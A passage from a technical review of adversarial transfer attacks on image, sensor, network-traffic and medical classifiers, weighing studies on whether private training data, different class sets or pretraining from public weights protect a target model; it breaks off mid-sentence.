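The MNIST networks shared either all of their training images or none. Richards and colleagues (2021) tested intermediate amounts of overlap in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*. They gave the surrogate and the target training sets of half the usual size, so that they could vary the number of shared images while each model still learned from the same amount of data. They also varied how many classes the two models had in common.

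Each combination of shared images and shared classes formed one cell of a grid. For most datasets, each cell was run five times, and the surrogate and target models always had the same architecture. The attack was projected gradient descent with 1,000 steps and a perturbation budget of 0.3. Success was measured only on test images from the shared classes.

If transfer fell steadily with overlap, success would have a strong positive correlation with both kinds of sharing on every dataset. It did not.

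| Dataset | Number of classes | Correlation of success with shared images | Correlation of success with shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 10 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Transfer success depended mainly on shared classes for the two datasets with ten classes, and mainly on shared images for the two with a hundred. One possible reason is the number of images per class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500, so a model trained on half of CIFAR-100 may rely much more on the particular images in its training set. But four datasets are too few to establish this, and they also differ in other ways.

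The negative figure for CIFAR-10 means that attacks tended to do better when the models shared fewer images. A defender would therefore conclude that private data helps if they tested it on CIFAR-100, but not if they tested it on CIFAR-10. Earlier work cited in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021) found that targeted attacks stayed effective even without shared images, provided that the label sets largely overlapped.

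### Why low class overlap makes attacks unpredictable

When the models shared few classes, attack success varied widely from run to run. All the test images came from those few classes, and some classes are much easier to attack than others, so the result depended heavily on which classes the models happened to share.

This makes an attacker's own tests an unreliable guide to whether the attack will work. They can train a stand-in for the target and measure how often the attack fools it, but the real target may have been trained on a different set of classes. This matters most to an attacker who gets only one attempt, since one who can submit thousands of images may not need a reliable estimate.

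A low average success rate across many runs is also little help to the defender in predicting how well a particular attacker will do, because the defender doesn't know which classes that attacker's surrogate has learned. Some of those runs may have had high success rates even though the average was low.

Some of the uncertainty about transfer remains even when the training data are identical. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained VGG-19 networks on the same CIFAR-10 images and varied only the random starting weights. An untargeted adversarial example from one surrogate fooled 36 of 100 such targets on average. When they repeated the attack from two surrogates with identical settings, the outcomes agreed 80% of the time, but mainly because many examples fooled no target at all. Without those examples, agreement fell to 27%.

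Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer poses little threat to a system whose attackers can't risk failing, such as someone trying to get past face recognition at an airport. But their attack produces examples very close to the surrogate's decision boundary. Szegedy and colleagues' smallest perturbations did too, and enlarging those from 0.06 to 0.1 raised the error on examples transferred between networks A and C from 5.9% to 43%. An attacker who uses the full perturbation budget probably has better odds than Katzir and Elovici reported.

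### How the masked attack deals with unknown classes

Richards and colleagues designed a version of projected gradient descent for attackers who don't know which classes the target has learned. It works as follows:

1. The attacker hides a random selection of the surrogate's class outputs, as if the surrogate had never learned those classes.
2. They compute a perturbation from the outputs that remain.
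3. They repeat this with other random selections, 100 in all.
4. They average the perturbations.

A small example shows why this could help. Suppose a surrogate looks at a truck and gives "truck" a probability of 90%, "car" 9% and "ship" 1%. If its class scores are linear in the input, with weights w for each class, the gradient of the usual loss is

0.09 · (w_car − w_truck) + 0.01 · (w_ship − w_truck)

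Nine-tenths of the weight goes on the direction towards "car". If the target has classes for trucks and ships but not cars, most of the perturbation pushes the image towards a label the target doesn't have. Hiding "car" directs the whole perturbation towards "ship". The attacker doesn't know which class the target lacks, so they average the perturbations for both possibilities. If half the masks hide "car" and half hide "ship", and every perturbation has the same length, the average gives the two directions equal weight. This average is less effective than the best perturbation for either target, but the attacker doesn't have to guess the target's classes.

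With the masked attack, success again varied regularly with the share of common images. An attacker who can estimate that share can therefore estimate a lower bound on their expected success, which the ordinary attack didn't allow. But the masked attack requires 25,000 gradients (250 steps with 100 masks each), compared with 1,000 for the ordinary attack.

An unusual label set helps the defender partly because it leaves the attacker uncertain about the classes. The masked attack reduces that uncertainty without querying the target, so the label set helps less.

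### Adversarial training when the models share few classes

In Richards and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training sometimes made the target easier to fool, lowering its accuracy under attack by up to 5.9 percentage points when the two models shared few classes.

But they trained both models this way, so the loss may come from a better surrogate rather than a weaker target. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results suggest this too, since surrogates trained on slightly perturbed images produced more transferable attacks than ordinary ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports a similar effect on 2,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 16/255, and warns that widespread adversarial training could give attackers unusually good surrogates.

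*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) offers some evidence against a simple link between a surrogate's robustness and the strength of its attacks. It ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their robustness to a white-box attack and tests one surrogate from each tenth of the ranking. The correlations between robustness and transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so the test can't rule out a moderate relationship. It also compares defended surrogates only with one another, so it doesn't show whether they produce stronger transfer attacks than undefended ones. To find the cause of the 5.9-point loss, researchers would have to train only one of the two models adversarially.

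### How well do the grid results hold up?

The perturbation budget of 0.3 is the main reason for caution. Richards and colleagues do not state the scale of the pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1 and the budget limits the change to each one, 0.3 is almost ten times the common limit of 8/255. An attacker could then turn every value between 0.2 and 0.8 into the same mid-grey, which would wipe out much of an ordinary photograph. (If they first rescaled the images to unit variance, as many researchers do, the real budget was much smaller.)

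Goodfellow argues that a perturbation budget should be as large as possible without changing the image's true class. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so they remain readable after a change of 0.3 per pixel, but colour photographs may not.

How much the training data affects transfer depends on the perturbation budget. In the MNIST experiment, training on separate halves of the data made little difference at the smaller perturbation size but a large difference at the bigger one. At a very large budget the difference should disappear again, because almost any attack succeeds. The correlations found at 0.3 may therefore not hold at 8/255.

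The long attack could bias the results in the other direction, because 1,000 steps are enough to fit the surrogate's peculiarities. Wang and colleagues' benchmark showed that a basic iterated attack can transfer less well than a single-step attack. But the attacker had the advantage of knowing the target's architecture.

The ImageNet figures are also less certain than the others because they come from single runs. Without repeats, nobody can tell how much of the variation between cells is chance, and run-to-run variation was one of the main findings on the other datasets.

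Only the class axis of the grid involves a distribution shift. The image axis compares samples from one distribution, like random halves of a medical archive. Because Richards and colleagues tested only images from shared classes, their results don't show how well an attacker can disguise an image from a class that the surrogate never learned. A target with many private classes may be safer than the success rates suggest.

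### What happens when the attacker holds part of the target's data

In the grid, both models always had the same amount of training data, but a real attacker who obtains a tenth of the target's images may have nothing else to train on. Li, Gao and Wang (2023) studied this case in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results, without anyone sharing their images. An attacker who takes part therefore knows some of the target's training data.

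Li and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 participants and trained surrogates on the images held by some of them. They limited perturbations to 8/255. They calculated the transfer rate using only adversarial examples that fooled the surrogate and came from images that the surrogate and the target had both originally classified correctly.

With a small convolutional network, transfer rose with the amount of data, from about 50% for a fifth of the images to 56.6% for all of them. With a ResNet-50, more overlap weakened the attack, and the transfer rate fell from about 90% for a fifth of the images to 71.9% for the full set.

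Li and colleagues suggest that two effects compete. A surrogate trained on few images is inaccurate, so more data helps at first. Once it is about as accurate as the target, the remaining difference is the training method, since they trained the surrogate in one place and the target by federated learning, across many participants. When they also used federated learning for the surrogate, the decline disappeared and the transfer rate rose to 99%. A single correlation coefficient is a poor description of a curve that rises and then falls, which is another reason to be careful with the grid's correlations.

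Transfer also changed when the overlap stayed at 100%. Li and colleagues trained a surrogate on all of CIFAR-10 and varied only how they distributed the same images among the target's participants. Attacks transferred less well when each participant held fewer classes. For the ResNet-50 with 100 participants, the rank correlation between the number of classes per participant and the transfer rate was 0.76.

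A surrogate trained on other images from the same distribution still produced weaker attacks than one trained on images from the target's training set. This agrees with the MNIST experiment and the CIFAR-100 results in the grid.

### Class proportions and kinds of image

Two datasets can contain the same classes in different proportions. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) measured this difference by adding up the gaps between the two datasets' class shares. If one dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs and the other has 90% cats and 10% dogs, the difference is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. They tested CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photos, at a budget of 8/255.

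As this distance grew, so did the gap between an adversarial example's loss on the attacker's model and its loss on the victim's. The rank correlations were above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other, although the relationship was not linear. Yet the gap gave no useful protection, since accuracy under attack without a defence stayed below 1% even when the participants' class proportions differed. These models are an easy case for the attacker because all participants start each round from the same averaged weights. Models that two organisations train separately would have less in common.

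The deepfake detectors of Mamede and colleagues are closer to that situation, since no two share a training run. To isolate the effect of training data, the researchers compared pairs of detectors with the same architecture and pretraining. Training on the same family of fakes raised the transfer rate by 3.19 percentage points under AutoAttack. The gain was 19.03 points under another attack, which averages its gradients over small rotations, shifts and noise so that it depends less on exact pixel positions. Sharing an exact architecture had a larger effect than sharing a family of fakes under AutoAttack (22.34 points) and a smaller one under the other attack (13.48 points). The effect of shared data thus depends strongly on the attack, which the defender doesn't choose.

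Transfer could be low even when the surrogate's training set included all of the target's fakes. Under the second attack, transfer between detectors trained on all four families and those trained only on face swaps, face reenactment or wholly synthetic faces averaged 24% to 34% in either direction. For detectors trained only on edited faces, it averaged 13% to 14%, although the combined set also contained all of their fakes. These averages don't adjust for architecture or pretraining, and each detector comes from a single training run, but the gap is large enough to show that the number of shared images is a poor predictor on its own.

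## What happens when the two datasets come from different sources?

Few attackers have a random half of the target's data, so most have to collect their own from another website, group of people or kind of sensor. When the attacker and the target both used ordinary photographs, getting them from different sources weakened attacks but did not stop them. The near-total failures come from studies in which the sensors, or even the task, also differed.

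### The eight cases of the DUMB scheme

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, describe trying to test the commercial models of large IT companies. They needed data to train a surrogate but did not know what data the companies had used. Their scheme sorts transfer attacks into eight cases, according to whether the surrogate and target match in **d**ataset so**u**rce, **m**odel architecture and class **b**alance (the proportions of the classes in the training data).

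| Case | Dataset source | Architecture | Class balance | Model pairs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same | 24 |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different | 72 |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same | 48 |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different | 144 |
| C5 | Different | Same | Same | 24 |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different | 72 |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same | 48 |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different | 144 |

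Alecci and colleagues trained 72 image classifiers on three binary tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they collected one dataset through Bing and another through Google, and kept 10,000 images of each after removing duplicates and checking the rest by hand. They used three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11) and four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80. They used each model as a surrogate to attack all 24 models for its task.

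They ran seven established attacks, most of them gradient-based, and six simple edits, such as blurring an image or covering part of it with a black square. They set each attack's strength to fool the attacker's own model as often as possible while keeping the images' average structural similarity to the originals at 0.4 or higher, where 1 means identical. This loose limit let them try perturbation budgets of up to 0.3, the figure Richards and colleagues used.

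Comparing C2 with C6, C3 with C7, or C4 with C8 isolates the effect of the source. Comparing C1 with C5 would exaggerate it, because in C1 the surrogate and the target are the same network, so the attacker has the target's exact weights as well as its data. Alecci and colleagues show the success rates for the eight cases as bar charts and state no figures for these contrasts, but they report that the attacks did better in C1, C2, C5 and C6, where the architectures match, and almost failed in the other four. Two of the four cases with matching architectures involve different data sources.

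Of the seven attacks, only TI-FGSM was designed to transfer. In telling men from women, it succeeded nearly every time in four of the eight cases. The overall pattern suggests that these were the four with matching architectures. If so, switching from Bing to Google images gave the target almost no protection.

Alecci and colleagues also tested the effect of source separately, using models trained on the 20/80 balance. They compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. Both directions involve a mismatch, so the test can show which target is easier to fool but not whether a mismatch protects either. On the men-and-women task, the Google-trained targets were easier to fool. They were also worse classifiers, with F1 scores (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) of 0.82 to 0.89, compared with 0.85 to 0.92 for the Bing-trained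 ones. On the cats-and-dogs task, the results were almost the same in both directions. Yet the paper reports a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01) for this task, so that figure may belong to the other one.

Class balance had a clearer effect. When only 20% of the target's training images belonged to a class, attacks on images of that class always succeeded, while images of the majority class were very hard to disguise. A model trained on such data tends to favour the majority label even without an attack. A defender whose class proportions differ from the attacker's therefore makes one class safer and the other more vulnerable, which is not worthwhile if the rare class matters more, as with malware.

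The study's design may understate the effect of the source for two reasons. Alecci and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks, so a surrogate and a target that started from the same weights would share features they had not learned from either dataset. They also describe removing duplicates within each dataset but not between the two, so an image that both search engines returned could be in both datasets.

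Like query-based attacks, the simple edits need no surrogate model. They beat the seven established attacks in 261 of 1,008 comparisons, mostly where the architectures differed.

### Does adversarial training survive a change of dataset?

Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, added adversarial training to the scheme. They trained target models in ten ways, one ordinary and nine using altered images, and attacked them using ordinarily trained surrogates. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, then applied the method to detectors of manipulated faces. They kept the classes balanced, which leaves only cases C1, C3, C5 and C7.

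The experiments used five detectors. Xception is a general-purpose image network, UCF detects traces common to different forgery methods, and RECCE is trained to reconstruct faces as well as classify them. SPSL and SRM detect traces in an image's frequencies and fine noise. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and FPBA, which also alters an image's frequencies, all with an L-infinity budget of 9/255. The datasets were FaceForensics++, which contains fakes made by four methods, and Celeb-DF-V2, which contains fakes made by one other face-swapping method.

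Serrano and colleagues trained every surrogate and every target on FaceForensics++, even in C5 and C7, which they present as cases in which attacker and defender have different datasets. Only the images under attack came from Celeb-DF-V2. In C5, an ordinary detector therefore faced adversarial examples crafted on its own weights, yet projected gradient descent succeeded 65.1% of the time, compared with 99.6% in C1. A difference between surrogate and target cannot explain that drop, because they were the same model. Using a surrogate with another architecture on the same images gave a slightly higher success rate of 66.7%.

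Ordinary errors also make these figures harder to interpret, because the success rate counts every attacked image that the target misclassifies. On images that had not been attacked, the detectors' average AUC was 0.954 on FaceForensics++ and 0.798 on Celeb-DF-V2, so some of the attacks counted as successful on Celeb-DF-V2 must involve images that the detectors would have got wrong anyway.

The benchmark shows how well adversarial training works on images from a new source. The table gives success rates averaged over the three attacks and five detectors.

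| Target's training | C1: same architecture, familiar source | C3: different architecture, familiar source | C5: same architecture, new source | C7: different architecture, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, crafted on the target's own architecture | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| All three attacks, crafted on the target's own architecture | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
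| All three attacks, crafted on all the architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |
| FPBA only, crafted on several architectures | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |

On FaceForensics++, adversarial training cut the attack success rate sharply, and the most varied training worked best against attacks from surrogates with other architectures. On Celeb-DF-V2, training on FPBA examples lowered the rate by only a few points, and most other versions of the training raised it. Yet the detectors' AUC on unaltered Celeb-DF-V2 images rose slightly, to between 0.817 and 0.829. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors had overfitted to the perturbations they saw in training.

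Serrano and colleagues crafted all the attacks on ordinary detectors, never on the adversarially trained ones, so even the 1.1% doesn't show how well a hardened detector would hold up against an attacker who knows its weights. The results also suggest that adversarial training on a defender's private data may not protect the model from adversarial examples that an attacker makes from other images.

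### Moving between people, body positions and sensor datasets

The strongest claims for private data come from a study of wearable sensors. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, attacked classifiers that recognise activities such as walking and sitting from 2.56-second stretches of accelerometer readings. They used three datasets:

- **UCI:** 30 people with a smartphone at the waist, recorded in a laboratory.
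- **MHEALTH:** 10 people with sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle.
- **Daily Log:** 7 people with a smartphone and a smartwatch, recorded during their normal routines.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained surrogates and targets on different people from one dataset, on different body positions in MHEALTH, and on different datasets. Both models were convolutional networks of the same design in every test. The researchers scaled the readings from −1 to 1 and used budgets from 0.1 to 0.9, so the largest budget allowed a change of almost half the range. The table covers the tests within a single dataset.

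| Surrogate and target trained on | Target's accuracy on the surrogate's data | Untargeted attacks | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people, MHEALTH | 81% | High success | Mostly failed |
| Different people, UCI | 62% | High success | Mostly failed |
| Different people, Daily Log | 34% | Lower success | 0% |
| Chest, then ankle | 19% | 0% to 40% | Almost 0% |
| Right wrist, then chest | 24% | Up to over 90% | Up to 80% |
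| Left ankle, then right wrist | 20% | Up to 98% | 0% |

They treated the target's accuracy on the surrogate's data as a sign of shared features, so they expected attacks to transfer better when it was higher. They plotted this accuracy against the success of a targeted iterated attack and concluded that the two rise together.

The table doesn't fit that rule well. The wrist-to-chest and ankle-to-wrist tests have nearly the same accuracy, yet targeted attacks reached 80% in one and 0% in the other. Between different people in MHEALTH, accuracy was 81% and targeted attacks mostly failed. Sah and Ghasemzadeh also suggest that attacks transfer better between sensors worn close together. This explanation fits the body-position results better, although it is based on only three pairs. Cross-testing was just as unreliable in the earlier linear example.

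Attacks between whole datasets were the least successful. With a budget of 0.5, an untargeted iterated attack from a UCI surrogate fooled an MHEALTH target 8% of the time, and one from a Daily Log surrogate fooled a UCI target 33% of the time. When Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained a neural network surrogate and several kinds of target model on the same UCI data, the same attack succeeded 84% to 90% of the time.

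Those tests differed in more than their data, though. The attack within UCI altered 45 summary statistics computed from each stretch of readings, whereas the attacks between datasets altered the raw readings. The datasets also differ in their sensors and activities, and UCI's creators filtered out noise while Daily Log's did not. Testing transfer to a second copy of the same convolutional network, trained on the same dataset, would have given a fairer baseline.

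The target's ordinary errors also make the success rates hard to interpret. Sah and Ghasemzadeh define success as the share of adversarial examples that fool the target. The ankle model misclassified 81% of unaltered chest readings, so if every wrong answer counted, attacks from chest to ankle should have scored about 81% even with tiny perturbations. They scored 0% to 40%, so the score must leave out ordinary errors in some way that the formula doesn't show.

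In the targeted tests, by contrast, the target model's ordinary errors seem to have counted as successful attacks. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, a single-step attack made its Daily Log surrogate label readings "sitting" only 0.43% of the time, but the UCI target did so 11.51% of the time. Transfer is unlikely to explain the higher rate when the attack almost always failed on the surrogate, so the UCI model probably labels some Daily Log readings "sitting" even when they are unaltered.

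Based on these results, Sah and Ghasemzadeh advise designers to train on private data. Their tests give some support for this as a defence against targeted attacks, which rarely transferred to different people, body positions or datasets. The support is weaker for untargeted attacks, which often transferred between people, and between body positions in two of the three tests.

### Botnet traffic and website names

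*Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks* (Nowroozi, Mekdad and colleagues, 2021) reports an even sharper failure of transfer. The study used three datasets and two convolutional networks, one with nine convolutional layers and the other with fifteen. The N-BaIoT dataset contains traffic from nine internet-connected devices, some of it produced by botnet malware, which hijacks such devices. The DGA dataset contains domain names, some genuine and some generated by malware, and RIPE Atlas contains internet measurements.

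They ran five attacks at various settings and listed the share of adversarial examples that fooled each target. Leaving out the attacks that failed on the surrogate itself, the listed rates average:

- 18% with the same dataset but a different architecture
- 2.7% with the same architecture but a different dataset
- 0.6% with both different

The datasets pose different problems, and a perturbation that makes botnet traffic look harmless has no obvious meaning for a network trained to classify domain names. We can therefore infer little from these averages about a defender who collects private examples of the same kind of traffic as the attacker, even though they make changing the data look far more protective than changing the architecture.

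A low rate here needn't mean the target is robust, either. A network that labels every unfamiliar input "malicious" would defeat any attempt to disguise malicious inputs, but it would be useless on unfamiliar data.

Attacks transferred poorly between architectures even when both models were trained on the same dataset. Only six of 35 such attacks fooled the target more than half the time, and three of those six succeeded every time. With the data still unchanged, replacing the target with an LSTM, a network that reads its input as a sequence, cut one attack's success rate from 99.6% to 23.6% and another's from 63% to 0.1%. In this setting, a defender could gain a lot of protection from an unusual architecture without any private data.

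### How often do studies give the attacker the target's data?

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, argue that most published success rates are too high because researchers let the attacker use the target's training data. They list 18 earlier attack methods. In at least 15 of the evaluations, the surrogate and target shared training data, and their labels overlapped in nearly all of them. The clear exceptions to sharing data are early experiments by Szegedy and colleagues and by Papernot and colleagues. The list agrees with what Bortsova and colleagues observed in 2020, though it is not a systematic survey.

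To see what happens without shared data, Jalwana and colleagues downloaded about 2 million photographs from Flickr, Google and similar services, using ImageNet's class names as search terms. They trained surrogates on 2, 14 or about 25 classes, with roughly 1,000 training images per class. The targets were a ResNet-50, a VGG-13 and a MobileNet-V2 trained on ImageNet. Ten of the surrogates' 25 labels weren't among the targets' labels.

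They then trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into perturbations, to fool a group of surrogates. The perturbations are universal, meaning each one should work on many images. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost on average. The last column is for surrogates trained on ImageNet itself, with the same 1,000 classes as the targets.

| Surrogates | Own photographs, 2 classes | Own photographs, 14 classes | Own photographs, 24 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
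|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.6 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | – | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | – | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

This comparison is the most useful of the group because the architectures stay the same within each row, and measuring the fall in accuracy avoids counting the target's ordinary errors as successful attacks. Attacks from 24-class surrogates trained without the target's data lowered accuracy by 4 to 14 points less than attacks from surrogates trained on ImageNet. They still lowered the targets' accuracy by more than 50 points.

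Even that modest gap isn't due to the source alone, since the ImageNet surrogates also had about 40 times as many classes and far more images. For the group of three surrogates, increasing the number of classes from 2 to 24 added 20 points, much more than going from 24 classes to ImageNet did. Richards and colleagues also found in their grid that the choice of classes can matter more than shared images.

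The source may not have changed much. ImageNet's creators also gathered photographs from the web, so both datasets probably contain many similar pictures of tanks and gorillas. Hospital scans from two machines could differ more. However, Jalwana and colleagues' attackers did not use the methods others have designed for mismatched data, and those methods might have narrowed the gap.

Jalwana and colleagues also attacked in the opposite direction, using ImageNet surrogates against models trained on the team's own photographs. Accuracy fell by an average of 31 points for targets with two classes, 38 points for those with 14, and 50 points for those with 25. The researchers conclude that two-class models are inherently more robust. Part of the difference may come from using accuracy loss as the measure, because a two-class model guessing at random is still right half the time, while a 25-class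 model is right only 4% of the time.

Few of these studies changed the training data and nothing else. The table sets their closest matched and mismatched results side by side.

| Study and attack | Matched data | Different data | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalwana and colleagues, universal perturbations | 58 to 72 points of accuracy lost | 54 to 58 points lost | Number of classes and images |
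| Serrano and colleagues, projected gradient descent across architectures | 89.8% | 66.7% | Only the attacked images came from another dataset, and both models had the same training data |
| Sah and Ghasemzadeh, untargeted iterated attack | 84% to 90% | 8% and 33% | Type of input, models, sensors and activities |
| Nowroozi and colleagues, average of attacks across architectures | 18% | 0.6% | The task itself |

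## Does private data protect a model built from public parts?

Most developers of image classifiers download a network already trained on a large public collection, usually ImageNet (pretraining), and continue training it on their own images (fine-tuning). Those images may be private, but an attacker can download the same starting weights. In experiments on medical images, private data weakened attacks between models trained from scratch. When the attacker's and target's models both started from ImageNet weights, an attack on a retinal classifier succeeded almost completely, even though the attacker had no images of the target's patients.

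### Separate patients, no shared weights

Bortsova and colleagues varied the training data while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Besides the retinal photographs, they used 112,120 chest X-rays labelled with 14 conditions and 327,680 small images of lymph-node tissue, some of which contained breast cancer that had spread. They divided the development images for each task into two halves that shared no patients and trained the target on the first half. They trained each surrogate on the first half, the second half, or half of the second half. They used two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and started every model from its own random weights.

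The table gives the target's AUC, where 0.5 is chance, averaged over the architectures and over single-step and iterated attacks.

| Surrogate's training data | Surrogate's architecture | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same half as the target | Same | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Other half | Same | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| A quarter, from the other half | Same | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
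| Same half as the target | Different | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Other half | Different | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| A quarter, from the other half | Different | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

When the surrogate and target had the same architecture, training the surrogate on other patients reduced the loss of AUC by about 30% for the retina and X-ray models and by 57% for the tissue model. The remaining loss came from the attack, not from noise in the image, since shuffling the pixel changes at random lowered the AUC by at most 0.01.

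When the architectures differed, using separate patients clearly helped only in the retina task. The other two targets gained 0.01 and 0.03, perhaps because changing the architecture had already removed most of the attack's effect.

In the retina task, the amount of data the attacker had mattered more than which patients it came from. Training the surrogate on different patients raised the target's AUC under attack from 0.44 to 0.56, and then halving the surrogate's training data raised it to 0.75. Retinal classifiers trained from scratch need many images, so the surrogate trained on less data had probably learned the task less well. In the tissue task, where a quarter of the data was still more than 70,000 images, halving the surrogate's data made no useful difference.

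These results come from one training run for each surrogate and target, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The halves also come from the same archives, so a hospital with different scanners or patients might gain more or less protection.

### What happens when both models start from ImageNet

In a second experiment, Bortsova and colleagues gave the surrogate and target the same training images and varied their starting weights. The table shows the target's AUC before and after the attack for pairs with the same architecture.

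| Target's start | Surrogate's start | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.94 to 0.00 | 0.78 to 0.31 | 0.87 to 0.61 |
| Random | Random | 0.86 to 0.44 | 0.75 to 0.48 | 0.87 to 0.41 |
| Random | ImageNet | 0.86 to 0.63 | 0.75 to 0.63 | 0.87 to 0.60 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.94 to 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.55 | 0.87 to 0.71 |

An AUC of 0.00 means the attack reversed the ranking, so practically every diseased eye scored below every healthy one. Pretraining made the retina model more accurate but far easier to attack. The effect was weaker for chest X-rays and reversed for tissue, where attacks transferred better between models that started from random weights.

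Two models with the same architecture start from identical ImageNet weights, which may lead them to learn similar features. This can't fully explain the transfer, because the attack also cut the retina model's AUC from 0.94 to 0.24 when the architectures differed. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models keep some features learned from ImageNet. The results across tasks support this, since pretraining raised accuracy most for the retina, slightly for X-rays and not at all for tissue, and transfer between pretrained models was also strongest for the retina and weakest for tissue.

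Training on private images cannot remove what a model has kept from its public starting point. Measuring how much private images help requires a test in which the target and the attacker's model both start from ImageNet weights but train on different patients. The closest test gave the target little private data. Each dataset was split in half, and the target trained on a tenth of the first half, which was about 3,900 retinal photographs, 4,000 X-rays or 14,900 tissue images. The attacker had all of the second half, roughly ten times as many images.

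| Both models' start | Architecture | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Same | 0.88 to 0.13 | 0.69 to 0.58 | 0.79 to 0.73 |
| ImageNet | Different | 0.88 to 0.45 | 0.69 to 0.62 | 0.79 to 0.75 |
| Random | Same | 0.61 to 0.60 | 0.64 to 0.63 | 0.81 to 0.78 |
| Random | Different | 0.61 to 0.60 | 0.64 to 0.63 | 0.81 to 0.79 |

Private data gave the pretrained retina model very little protection. The X-ray and tissue models lost much less performance under attack. The models trained from scratch hardly changed under attack, but the retina model's AUC of 0.61 is too low to be useful. The tissue task was the only one in which training from random weights on a small private dataset produced a model that was both fairly accurate and hard to attack.

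Bortsova and colleagues changed the target's patients and the size of its dataset together, and no surrogate shared the small target's data, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the protection came from privacy. They also didn't combine shared ImageNet weights with a large private dataset, where the additional fine-tuning data might move a model further from its public starting point.

A more recent medical study does not close that gap. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested seven ImageNet models on four medical datasets and reported average transfer rates of 52.8% to 100%, depending on the dataset and architecture family. But they did not fine-tune the models, and they counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success, even though models never trained on a medical task would get many of the images wrong without an attack.

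### Attacking the public model directly

An attacker who knows which public model the target came from may not need to train a surrogate at all. Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, tested an attack by Shahbaz Rezaei and Xin Liu that uses only the public model. It looks for a small change δ to the image x that minimises

‖g(x + δ) − t‖²

g(x) is the list of numbers that the public network computes just before its final layer. The vector t has one very large entry and zeros everywhere else, so the attack pushes the network towards an extreme internal response, whatever the image shows. If the fine-tuned model still computes similar features, its final layer receives a similarly distorted input and probably gives a wrong label. The attacker needs no training images, labels or knowledge of the target's classes.

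Chin and colleagues adapted a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to five small datasets: dog breeds, bird species, human actions, indoor scenes and flowers. Each table cell gives the accuracy on ordinary images, then the attack's success rate, both in percent. The success rate counts only images that the target model classified correctly before the attack.

| How the developer trained the target | Dogs | Birds | Actions | Indoor scenes | Flowers |
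|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced the last layer only | 84, 96 | 67, 96 | 74, 92 | 73, 89 | 89, 86 |
| Fine-tuned every layer | 82, 89 | 78, 50 | 77, 74 | 75, 55 | 96, 14 |
| Fine-tuned, keeping features close to the public model's (DELTA) | 84, 96 | 79, 59 | 78, 94 | 78, 80 | 96, 44 |
| Trained from random weights | 71, 6 | 70, 6 | 52, 6 | 60, 7 | 87, 3 |
| Renofeation | 78, 10 | 79, 3 | 79, 7 | 77, 11 | 96, 3 |

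Fine-tuning every layer on new data protected models better than replacing only the last layer, but the benefit varied greatly. It cut the attack's success rate from 86% to 14% for flowers, but only from 96% to 89% for dogs. All the dog images come from ImageNet, so fine-tuning on them required little change to the model. Across the methods and datasets, the more a model's weights or features differed from those of the public model, the less often the attack worked.

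Theory helps to explain the first row. Suppose a developer keeps a public network g fixed and uses private data only to learn the final layer, with weights W and class scores f. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved that a perturbation δ cannot change the predicted label y if

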